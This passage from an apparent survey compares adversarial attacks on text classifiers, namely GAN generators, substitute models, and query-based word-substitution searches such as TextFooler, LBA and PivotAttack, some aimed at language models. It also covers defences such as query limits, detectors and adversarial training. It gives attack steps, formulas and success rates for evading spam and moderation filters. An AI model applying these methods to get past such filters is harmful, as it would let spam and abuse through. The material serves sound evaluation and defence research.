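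An attacker with this much information hardly needs a generator. Wong used standard software with its usual smoothing setting, so an attacker who had the labelled training emails could recompute the filter's weights without querying it. Lowd and Meek had already pointed this out for naive Bayes filters.

Sharing a corpus matters even when the attacker cannot recover the parameters, because classifiers learn the peculiarities of their training texts. Enron was an energy company, so the filter learned to treat words like "hourahead" as signs of legitimate mail. Wong's generator could exploit this because it had learned the same words from Enron's mail. A spammer with ordinary emails from somewhere else would probably never try "hourahead", and the word would be much less useful against another company's filter. An attack tested on a shared corpus may therefore exploit both general weaknesses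 of the classifier and peculiarities of the corpus that an outsider could not have known.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy were more careful, assuming that the attacker has no knowledge of the target's training data and giving the generator only reviews that the target had not trained on. But these reviews still come from the same website and resemble the target's training texts in subject, style and labelling. In their conclusion, they describe producing more synthetic data "in the distribution of the target model's training data" as a main challenge, and say that doing so could improve their model significantly. They evidently expected this similarity to matter, but they did not measure its effect.

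Ren and colleagues trained the generator and the target on the same labelled reviews. This adds less to the attacker's knowledge than it would in the other attacks, because the attacker here can already read the target's parameters. The attacker still needs labelled texts to train the discriminators.

In Zhao, Dua and Singh's method, the GAN's training sentences have to resemble the sentences under attack, but not necessarily the target's training data. In their entailment tests, all three came from SNLI. They also used the same GAN to search for faulty translations by Google Translate, which Google had trained for a different task. The search found some, but the paper gives only examples and no success rate, so it does not show whether a shared corpus would have made the attack easier.

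### How to measure the advantage

To measure the effect of a shared corpus, researchers could run the same attack with auxiliary texts from different sources. The target, the texts under attack, the number of auxiliary texts and the number of queries would have to stay the same. Let $s_{\text{own}}$ be the success rate with the target's own training texts, $s_{\text{corpus}}$ the rate with other texts from the same corpus, and $s_{\text{other}}$ the rate with texts for the same task from another source. Then

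$$s_{\text{own}}-s_{\text{other}}=(s_{\text{own}}-s_{\text{corpus}})+(s_{\text{corpus}}-s_{\text{other}})$$

The first bracket is the advantage of having the exact training texts, and the second is the advantage of having texts from the same corpus. Vijayaraghavan and Roy measured only the middle case, $s_{\text{corpus}}$. They did not repeat their attack with texts from another source, and neither did Wong or Ren and colleagues.

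Guo and colleagues ran the closest test on text, a transfer attack with substitutes trained either on the target's own texts or on another collection. Using the other collection made little difference against a film-review classifier but considerably weakened the attack on a Yelp-review classifier. These comparisons measure the left side of the equation, so they cannot separate the two advantages. The Yelp collection is also far larger than the film-review collection, and a substitute trained on fewer texts might have done worse even if those texts had come from Yelp.

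The choice of outside source can also matter. An attacker who made no queries to Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter had to add about five times as many words when they came from Reuters news as when they came from the best public source.

Experiments on images gave similar results. When Papernot and colleagues started training their substitute on digits drawn on a trackpad instead of ones from the standard collection, slightly fewer of the adversarial images misled the target. They also started with 100 digits instead of 150, which may explain part of the drop. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), a more systematic study of image tasks, found that transfer attacks are less effective when the attacker's data come from a different source or have a different class balance than the target's, or when the attacker trains a different type of model.

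Na and colleagues used only texts from another collection, so a shared corpus cannot have inflated their results. But they did not repeat the attack with the target's own corpus, so it is unclear how much using outside texts lowered their success rates.

### Do real attackers resemble those in the experiments?

Gilmer and colleagues argued that much research on defences had little to do with real security problems. They criticised a set of rules used in well over fifty papers, mostly about images, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system where an attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. A common motivating example was an altered stop sign that confuses a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

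They exempted some earlier work on spam from this criticism. In their classification, a spammer may send any message that delivers the advertisement, and doesn't have to stay close to an existing one. Many of the attacks on text restrict the attacker more than this. Wong rewards the generator for keeping each rewrite similar to a given text, as do Vijayaraghavan and Roy. This suits someone with one particular message to deliver, but restricts a spammer unnecessarily. Ren and colleagues' generator, which writes new reviews, is closer to the spammer's real situation. Experiments can therefore restrict the attacker's choice of text too much while also giving the attacker too much information.

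For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's deep learning phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data, and those in a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

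This evidence fits the claim that attackers prefer simple methods, but neither search was likely to find gradient-based attacks. A spam message that gets through because of such an attack looks like any other missed spam, and few people would report it as an AI incident. The phishing data include only pages the detector was unsure about, so they would omit any page it confidently accepted as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

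*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, and adds that outsiders are not supposed to be able to query them. But its evidence about past attackers comes from Apruzzese and colleagues' work.

Attacks are also possible without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best one. Among the attacks in the table, only the one by Ren and colleagues needs the target's gradients.

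Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, is a more serious problem for attacks that depend on queries. Its several layers combine machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. The system uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The final decision depends on several layers and comes with a delay. A spammer who tried to train Wong's generator against such a system would have to get thousands of messages past the first layers and would receive no score in return.

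Counting queries also leaves out the attacker's working time. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Four leading security conferences published 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Only three of those papers gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the cost of human work.

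In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI. They found that researchers often assume more access to models and training data, and larger query budgets, than an attacker would have in practice, which supports part of this criticism. The survey covers the opportunities attackers have and doesn't show how attackers have used them.

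The main reply is that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Cryptographers apply the same rule to ciphers, which should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything but the key. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a machine learning defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. They examined nine defences accepted by a leading conference that year and got around seven. Some defences made the usual gradient-based attacks fail without removing the weaknesses those attacks exploit, so an attacker with a better method could still find adversarial examples.

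This is a good reason to test a classifier against an attacker with full access. If the test finds the best possible attack of a given kind, a less informed attacker restricted to the same changes cannot do better. But a poorly run test can miss that attack. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a model seems to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one, and treat it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete. For example, attacks computed from a substitute's gradients fooled Papernot and colleagues' digit classifier almost four times as often as attacks computed from the classifier's own gradients.

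Much of this dispute comes from treating one success rate as a measure of both a classifier's weaknesses and the risk from outsiders. Ren and colleagues' rate of about 90% on short film reviews is evidence that their target has serious weaknesses. The critics are right that it doesn't estimate how often an outsider would succeed or how many people would try, but their evidence doesn't show that the weaknesses are harmless.

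Researchers still disagree about the value of defences that work only against poorly informed attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues consider them worthwhile because such attackers are more common, while those who argue against relying on attackers' ignorance consider them temporary at best. How long they last depends on how easily an attacker can learn more. The operator of a spam filter can train it on private mail and avoid directly telling senders how it classified their messages, so outsiders may stay poorly informed for a long time. A sentiment classifier that anyone can query is much less protected, since Krishna and colleagues found that they could copy one cheaply.

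## How do these attacks compare with querying the classifier directly?

An attacker who can query the target classifier doesn't have to train a model. They can take one text, find the words that most affect the classifier's output, and replace them until the label changes. This direct search needs no auxiliary texts, but the attacker has to repeat it for every text. DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler all work roughly this way, and several researchers have compared them with their own trained generators.

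### Ranking the words and replacing them

Trying every possible edit would take far too many queries, so the attacker first ranks the words by importance. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) did this with score access in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, which introduced DeepWordBug. One of their rankings replaces each word with an "unknown" marker and records how far the target's score falls. Another sends only the end of the text, with and without the word in question:

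$$F(x_i,\dots,x_n)-F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

$F$ is the target's score and $x_i$ is the word being ranked. Each ranking takes about one query per word. DeepWordBug then misspells the highest-ranked words, for example turning "Team" into "Taem" or "Texm". A word-based classifier has a fixed vocabulary, so it treats nearly every misspelled word as unknown.

On Enron emails, 30 misspellings lowered the accuracy of a word-based LSTM from 96.4% to 25.8%. Misspelling 30 random words lowered it only to 67.8%, so ranking the words matters a lot. A character-based network was harder to mislead, and its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 75.4% at worst.

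DeepWordBug doesn't check the label after each edit, so it uses up its allowance of edits even if the first one was enough. Thirty misspelled words are about a sixth of an average Enron email, but about three quarters of an average news story in the same experiments, which had only 41 words. Vijayaraghavan and Roy objected that misspelling too many words can destroy a text's meaning.

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with synonyms and stops as soon as the label changes. It also requires score access. To rank a word $w_i$ in a text $X$ with correct label $Y$, it deletes the word and measures the fall in the score for that label:

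$$I_{w_i}=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X\setminus w_i)$$

If deleting a word changes the label, the rise in the new label's score also counts toward that word's importance. TextFooler skips function words such as "the" and starts with the most important remaining word. It collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that make the sentence too different from the original according to a sentence encoder. It then queries the target with each remaining candidate. If any change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the score for the correct label and moves on to the next word.

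| Target | Texts (average length in words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Entailment, SNLI (8) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| BERT | Film-review sentences (20) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| BERT | News subjects (43) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| BERT | Yelp reviews (152) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| BERT | Whole film reviews (215) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
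| Convolutional network | Whole film reviews (215) | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 524 |

The number of queries grows with the length of the text. When Jin and colleagues changed randomly chosen words instead of the most important ones, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell only to 68.3%. In their study, human readers' labels for the original and altered texts matched for 92% of film-review sentences altered to mislead an LSTM and 85% of entailment texts altered to mislead BERT.

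### Searching with labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't rank words this way, because most single edits don't change the label. Many label-only attacks therefore start by replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes. The resulting text is usually poor, so they then improve it while keeping the wrong label.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, made this second stage more efficient (this is a different Guo from the 2021 paper on text transformers). Their attack, published in July 2026, first puts back as many original words as it can. It then repeatedly proposes a new synonym at one of the changed positions, and decides whether the proposal is worth a query by estimating how promising it is:

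$$\pi(x')=A(x')\cdot Q(x',x)$$

$Q$ measures the quality of the new text $x'$, combining its similarity to the original $x$, the share of words changed, grammar and fluency. $A$ is higher for positions where changes have produced the wrong label more often so far. The attack usually rejects proposals whose estimate is low compared with that of the current text. Rejected proposals use no queries, because the attack sends only accepted ones to the target. It accepts a few low-estimate proposals by chance, which stops the search from settling too early on one combination of words.

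| Target | Texts | Queries allowed | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film-review sentences | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| BERT | Film-review sentences | 100 | 93.6% | 12.4% |
| BERT | Yelp reviews | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | Film-review sentences | 50 | 71.7% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | Yelp reviews | 200 | 50.7% | 22.3% |

It isn't clear which OpenAI model the last two rows refer to. The paper calls it GPT-4o but gives its full name as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", and "tts" normally stands for text-to-speech.

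Four older label-only attacks in the comparison have the same success rates as LBA, because all five start with the same random replacements. LBA's advantage is in the quality of its texts. With 50 queries per film-review sentence, it changed 14.0% of the words, while the best of the others changed 21.6%. But ten volunteers gave the original label to only 70.4% of the LBA texts made with 100 queries. If the 50 texts they labelled were typical, about 66% of the attacks on BERT in the second row produced adversarial texts, rather than 93.6%. The true share may be somewhat higher, because people also mislabel some unaltered reviews.

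Attacks with access to the classifier's scores did worse than LBA with the same number of queries. With 50 queries, TextFooler misled BERT on 13.7% of the film-review sentences. It uses about 20 of those queries to rank the words, and it abandons a text if no replacement passes its similarity checks, whereas LBA has no minimum similarity. With 150 queries, TextFooler reached 73.2%, compared with LBA's 94.6%.

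*PivotAttack*, published in March 2026, starts from the original text instead of a heavily altered one. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, look for a small set of words $S$ that holds the label in place. They keep these words, change others at random to get a text $z$, and estimate how often the target $f$ still gives the original label:

$$p_S=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(z\mid S)}\big[\mathbf{1}(f(x)=f(z))\big]$$

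$\mathcal{D}(z\mid S)$ is the distribution of texts that keep every word in the set $S$. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not quite enough to secure the label, but keeping "character" as well was. The attack adds words to the set one at a time, using a statistical procedure to choose which candidate set to query next, and then replaces the words in the set with close synonyms. If random changes almost never affect a text's label, the attack stops early to save queries.

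All the success rates below are for 100 queries per text. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 are language models, and "zero-shot" means they classified the texts without further training for the task.

| Target | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | Subjects of Yahoo questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 9.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5, trained for the task | 32.1% | 3.9% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 44.1% | 16.1% | 93.5% |
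| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 62.2% | 39.8% | 88.7% |

Many Yahoo questions fit more than one subject, which may be why changing about 1% of the words changed nearly all of the zero-shot labels. Choosing which words to change helped only a little in a test on an LSTM, where changing randomly selected words instead lowered the success rate on film-review sentences from 50.6% to 46.0%.

The two papers' success rates can't be compared directly. Both teams ran an older attack called LeapAttack against BERT on film-review sentences with 100 queries, but Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 93.6% and Liang and colleagues report 37.6%. The most likely reason is that the attack could change more words in Guo and colleagues' tests. The texts that fooled BERT differed from the originals in 17.0% of their words in those tests, compared with 5.0% in Liang and colleagues' tests.

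### Stricter checks on meaning and grammar

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, had already found that such limits can matter more than the search method. They asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answer was 3.28, below the 4 they considered the minimum. In half of the pairs, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. In one case, TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which seems reasonable for the altered text.

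Morris and colleagues then reran TextFooler with stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9 and between whole texts to 0.98, and rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error. They used human ratings to help choose these thresholds.

| Texts | Success with usual checks | Success with strict checks | Meaning rating, usual and strict |
|---|---|---|---|
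| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 and 4.18 |
| Whole film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 and 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 and 3.94 |
| Entailment, SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| Entailment, MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

Nearly all of the drop in success rates came from the limits on meaning. Removing the grammar check raised the rates by less than two percentage points, but removing the limit on word similarity brought them back to between 52.9% and 87.1%.

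An adversarial text, in the sense used here, has to keep its correct label but not its exact meaning, so these results don't mean that only 5% to 15% of TextFooler's attacks produce one. A reader may think that an edit changes what a review says and still call the review negative, which would explain how Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement on labels. A limit strict enough to exclude most bad edits will also exclude many harmless ones. A spammer has even less reason to care about grammar, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that some situations call for looser limits.

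Results from Morris and colleagues cast doubt on comparisons between attacks that follow different rules. TextFooler had higher published success rates than an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, but it also accepted less similar synonyms. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under TextFooler's usual limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of film-review sentences and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. Under stricter limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic algorithm needed more than 40 times as many queries in both cases.

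The same problem affects comparisons between trained generators and direct search. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's generator can paraphrase, so it may have beaten DeepWordBug's success rate partly by changing the meaning more. Ren and colleagues' lead of two percentage points over TextBugger is also too small to mean much without a common standard. Comparisons within one attack are more reliable. TextFooler, for example, replaced words by the same rules with and without its ranking.

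*Elephant in the Room*, another 2020 evaluation, also found that most attacks misled their targets but often produced unnatural texts and failed to preserve the original label.

### What does each text cost?

Training a generator or a substitute model is a fixed cost that an attacker can spread over many texts. Direct search has no fixed cost, but the attacker pays for every text. If training takes $F$ queries, and altering one text takes $c_g$ queries with the trained model and $c_d$ with direct search, the two methods cost the same after

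$$N=\frac{F}{c_d-c_g}$$

texts. As an illustration, take Vijayaraghavan and Roy's attack on whole film reviews, which used about 45,000 queries if they trained for one pass. Their generator then needs no queries to rewrite a text. TextFooler used an average of 524 queries per review against the same kind of target, a word-based convolutional network. The break-even number is

$$N=\frac{45{,}000}{524-0}\approx 86$$

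reviews. The paper doesn't give the number of passes, and with ten passes of reinforcement learning the total would be about 315,000 queries and the break-even number about 600.

This favours the generator for large batches, but only if its texts work equally well. TextFooler lowered its target's accuracy to zero, while the generator lowered its target's to 18.5%. The two experiments were separate, so part of this gap may come from differences in the targets or in which changes each attack allowed. Still, direct search has an advantage because it can keep trying changes to a particular text until one succeeds. A generator that produces one rewrite without querying the target gets no feedback on whether the rewrite worked.

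A substitute takes more queries to build when it has to imitate a large classifier. He and colleagues used 520,000 queries to copy a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews. At TextFooler's 827 queries per review, that would be enough to attack about 630 reviews directly. Only about a third of the texts made against the copy misled the target. If the operator retrains the classifier, all the queries used to build the substitute can also be wasted, whereas direct search runs against the new version.

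Running TextFooler on a different model to save queries doesn't work well either. Jin and colleagues took film reviews that had misled one of their three classifiers and gave them to the other two, which still classified 74.9% to 90.2% of them correctly. All three were trained on the same texts, but none was a copy of another. TextFooler fits its edits closely to the model it queries, so they work well on that model but transfer poorly to others.

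Strict checks on meaning also increase the number of queries direct search needs for each success. In Morris and colleagues' test on film-review sentences, TextFooler used an average of 77 queries per text and succeeded 91.1% of the time, or about 85 queries per success. With the strict checks, it had few candidates left to try, so it used only 27 queries per text, but it needed about 256 per success. A generator would benefit from this only if more of its own rewrites passed the same checks.

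If the attacker can't query the classifier, direct search isn't possible, so an attack such as Q-FAKER has to rely on a model that the attacker trains or already has.

### Why GANs lost ground

Problems with GANs also made direct search more appealing. According to Jin and colleagues, researchers turned to simpler edits partly because GANs were hard to use on text and partly because moving a point in the latent space could change the text's meaning.

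The usual alternative to a GAN is a language model trained to predict the next word of real sentences. During training, the model always sees the real preceding words, but when it writes, it continues from its own words, and its mistakes may build up. A GAN's generator trains on its own output, so many researchers expected it to write better text. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues found that it did not write better text than the language model (*Language GANs Falling Short*, 2018).

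Most earlier papers had measured only the quality of the generated sentences, so a generator that repeated one good sentence forever would get an excellent score. To show how misleading this is, Caccia and colleagues lowered the temperature of an ordinary language model, which makes it choose likely words more often. On a common test of quality, where lower scores are better, the best published GAN had scored 6.91. The language model scored 9.40 at its normal temperature and 4.58 at a temperature near zero, where it produced the same sentence every time.

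They therefore compared the models at many temperatures, measuring both quality and diversity. At any given level of diversity, the language model produced better text than the GANs, even though the researchers had tried six times as many settings for their own GAN. On news sentences, they measured how much each model's text overlapped with real news (higher is better) and how much its sentences overlapped with each other (lower is better). The language model did better on both, scoring 0.32 and 0.41, against 0.27 and 0.51 for LeakGAN, one of the strongest GANs. The language model was also easier to train and needed less computation.

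The diversity of their GAN's output dropped sharply as soon as training against the discriminator began. Most of the published GAN programs they tried were also prone to extreme mode collapse, the same failure that ended all of Wong's runs.

These comparisons used small models trained from scratch, and later GANs improved. *InitialGAN* (2022) claims to be the first text GAN to outperform ordinary language-model training without any pretraining. It also says that training is seriously limited by its slowness, since the generator has to write each sentence one word at a time. A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, is ordinarily trained on all the words of a sentence at once, which makes it practical to learn from very large collections of text.

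By then, attackers could get fluent text from public pretrained models. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists two BERT-based attacks from 2020, BAE and BERT-ATTACK. Roth and colleagues later trained a T5 paraphraser instead of building a generator from scratch. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) notes that newer architectures had overtaken GANs at generating language.

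Even if a GAN is no longer the best way to generate fluent sentences, a discriminator can still help an attacker keep the labels correct, as it did for Ren and colleagues.

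## What can the operator of a classifier do?

Attackers need some combination of queries, scores, freedom to query unnoticed, and a substitute model that shares the target classifier's weaknesses. An operator can take each of these away, at least in part, or retrain the classifier to have fewer weaknesses.

| Defence | What the attacker loses | Attacks it hinders | Attacks it leaves untouched | Cost to honest users |
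|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query limits | Cheap, plentiful queries | Training a generator against the target, copying with many queries | Copying with a few hundred queries, no-query attacks | Large jobs take longer |
| Hiding scores | A reward for partial progress | Wong's generator, TextFooler | Label-only and no-query attacks | No way to tell borderline cases from clear ones |
| Monitoring queries | The chance to query unnoticed | Collecting labels for a substitute, direct search | A finished generator, no-query attacks | False alarms, and the operator keeps a record of their texts |
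| "Null" label | Transfer from a substitute | Transfer attacks on images | Unknown for text | The classifier may refuse unusual but genuine inputs |
| Adversarial training | Weaknesses that ordinary training leaves | Many kinds of edit | The attack used in training may still work fairly often | Possibly more mistakes on ordinary texts |

### Limiting queries and hiding scores

A daily limit mostly affects attackers who train a model on the target's answers. At 1,000 queries a day, the limit Shi and colleagues worked under, Vijayaraghavan and Roy's generator would need about 45 days for one pass of training, and Krishna and colleagues' sentiment queries would take 68 days. But Dai and colleagues' largest query budget, 960, fits into a single day, and an attacker using LBA with 50 queries per text could attack 20 film-review sentences a day. Attackers can also try to get more out of a limited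 number of queries, as Shi and colleagues did with a GAN.

Lowering the limit to 100 calls would stretch Dai and colleagues' attack to ten days, but it would also make the service useless to a newspaper with thousands of reader comments to screen. An attacker can get around either limit by opening more accounts.

Experiments on images suggest that limiting queries does more to prevent transfer than to prevent copying. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied a classifier of handwritten digits. Their substitute agreed with the target on 82.9% of test images after 100 queries and on 97.9% after 102,400. Adversarial images made against the substitute produced the intended wrong digit 6.5% of the time with 100 queries and 39.3% of the time with 102,400.

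Hiding the scores has a similar effect. In the same experiments, labels alone were enough to train a substitute that agreed closely with the target, but attacks transferred better in every setting when the substitute was trained on scores. The copies of text classifiers in He et al. behaved the same way. Hiding the scores is far more effective against Wong's generator, which could have learned almost nothing from labels alone.

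Some operators return slightly altered scores instead of hiding them. According to *D-ADD* (2025), this gives almost no protection against label-only copying. The alteration normally leaves the most probable class unchanged so that honest users still get the right answer, and an attacker can keep that class and ignore the numbers. Hiding the scores completely is a problem for moderators who want to send only the borderline comments to a human reader.

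### Watching for unusual queries

An operator can also look for signs that someone is collecting labels to train a substitute. PRADA, Juuti and colleagues' detector, measures the distance from each new query a client sends to that client's nearest earlier query with the same label. With ordinary queries, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. But Papernot and colleagues' method makes each new image by moving an old one a fixed step, so the same few distances keep recurring.

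Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes the outliers and measures how well the rest fit a bell curve, using the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\,d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in ascending order, $\bar d$ is their average, and the constants $a_i$ come from the values expected under a bell curve. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve well, and PRADA raises an alarm if $W$ falls below a threshold.

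In tests on digit images, PRADA detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, only 20 of which were artificial images, and raised no false alarms. It detected Juuti and colleagues' own attack after 130 queries, early enough to keep transfer low, but by then the substitute was a fairly good copy that agreed with the target on about 83% of images. Most of that agreement came from the first 100 natural images.

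To catch every attack on a traffic-sign classifier, Juuti and colleagues had to set a stricter threshold. This caused many false alarms when a simulated car sent a series of photographs of the same sign, because legitimate queries can also be closely related.

PRADA works less well on text because attackers usually collect texts and rarely create them by moving a fixed distance from an existing one. *D-ADD* reports that PRADA also misses attacks that query image classifiers with natural images from another collection. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied the original PRADA to text queries. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of the harmless users and 49.0% of the attackers, so its alarms did not help the operator distinguish between them.

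Liu and colleagues proposed a different test, which asks whether recent queries as a group resemble past traffic. A language model turns each query into a vector, and the detector compares 1,500 recent queries with samples of earlier, harmless ones. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,x')+\operatorname{avg}\,k(y,y')-2\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,y)$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two queries are. Here $x$ and $x'$ are past queries, and $y$ and $y'$ are recent ones. If both groups come from the same source, queries are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. The operator sets the threshold by comparing batches of harmless queries with each other, so no examples of attacks are needed.

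The tests covered 14 combinations of harmless and attacking queries, including queries made with Krishna and colleagues' and Dai and colleagues' methods.

| Attacker's share of the 1,500 queries | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The closest competitor caught 70.5% of batches at the 5% level, but it flagged 14.2% of the harmless ones. That many false alarms would overwhelm the people who investigate them.

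These results probably overstate how well the detector works. In most of the tests, the harmless queries came from the same collection as the past traffic, while the attacker's came from elsewhere, often Wikipedia. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise a change of source. If so, it could flag a customer who starts sending a new kind of text, and it might miss an attacker who sends real film reviews to a film-review classifier.

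The detector also needs a lot of traffic. In a test on five of the combinations, with attacking queries making up 5% of each batch, it caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100. An attacker with a budget of 960 queries would finish before filling a batch of 1,500 alone. The operator can combine queries from many users, but then can't tell from an alarm which user is the attacker.

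Direct search leaves a different trace, because the attacker sends many versions of one text. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries to recognise such sequences. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster system that turns each image into a short set of codes and raises an alarm when a new image shares many codes with an earlier one. The system usually detected attacks after two to six queries, although they needed thousands to succeed. It does not look for substitute training, and the paper leaves text for future work.

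The same idea should work for text, since TextFooler's successive queries often differ by a single word. But a company checking a thousand individually addressed copies of a newsletter also submits nearly identical texts, which could cause false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks such systems can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

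### Refusing suspect inputs

None of this affects an attacker who makes adversarial texts elsewhere and submits only the finished ones. The operator then has to deal with the text itself. One early proposal was to give the classifier an extra "null" label for inputs that look tampered with. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues developed it in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) to stop adversarial examples from transferring between image classifiers.

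They first trained a classifier normally and measured how much of an image an attacker had to change to mislead it. If changing at most 5% of the pixels was enough for 30% of the images, for instance, an image with 5% of its pixels changed got a null probability of 0.3. They then trained the classifier on both clean and altered images. For an altered image with null probability $p$, the target value for the correct class was

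$$q\,(1-p)$$

where $q$ is the value for a clean image, 0.9 for digits. The other classes shared what remained. A slightly altered image thus kept its original label, while a heavily altered one became null. Labelling every altered image null would have made the classifier reject ordinary images that differ a little from its training data.

The attackers had at most a few hundred labelled images, and an attack counted as a failure if the target returned "null". On digits, no adversarial image transferred. On traffic signs, almost none did when the attack changed only a few pixels, and fewer than 10% did when it could change every pixel slightly. Accuracy on clean images changed little, from 99.35% to 99.46% on digits and from 97.77% to 97.37% on signs. Querying the target did little to improve the substitute, because most queries returned "null".

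Hosseini and colleagues tested the method only on images, so these figures can't be used to predict how well it would work on text. An operator could replace the share of altered pixels with the share of altered words, but changing a single word can change the correct label. Honest writers also misspell words, so the classifier might learn to refuse text from people who write badly.

A more common check for text measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. This check should catch strings of unrelated words like those Wong's generator produced. It worked poorly against the attacks in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which targeted large language models used for tasks such as classifying spam and hate speech. The adversarial texts read naturally, so their perplexity was about the same as that of ordinary texts.

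An attacker can also make a detector less useful by causing false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) alters texts so that the detector reports an attack even though the classifier still labels them correctly. The attack worked on several combinations of detectors and classifiers without lowering the classifiers' accuracy. If a service sends every suspect text to human moderators, enough of these false alarms could lead them to ignore the detector.

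### Training on the attacker's texts

In adversarial training, the operator generates adversarial texts and trains the classifier to label them correctly. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different Li from Blacklight's) introduced GREATER, which does this with a classifier that separates machine-written from human-written text. As in a GAN, the classifier and an adversary train against each other. The adversary edits machine-written texts to make them pass as human.

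The adversary has its own substitute model, which helps it estimate how important each word is. It replaces the most important words one at a time, querying the classifier after each change, until the answer becomes "human". It then restores every word it can without losing that result. In each training step, the adversary is updated first and produces new texts, and the classifier then learns from both versions of each text:

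$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(c\mid x)-\log P(c\mid\tilde x)$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $\tilde x$ is the edited version, and $c$ is their shared label. The label is more reliable than in most adversarial training on text, because a machine-written text stays machine-written after a program edits it.

The table shows the share of machine-written texts that were misclassified as human-written under each attack. CERT-ED, the best of the other defences tested against every attack, trains the classifier on texts with randomly deleted words.

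| Attack | No defence | CERT-ED | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 70.6% | 32.1% | 3.5% |
| Look-alike letters, hidden characters and changed capitals | 34.7% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| TextFooler | 72.3% | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.5% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| GREATER's own adversary | 96.6% | 62.2% | 46.1% |
| Average of all attacks tested | 45.2% | 15.7% | 5.5% |

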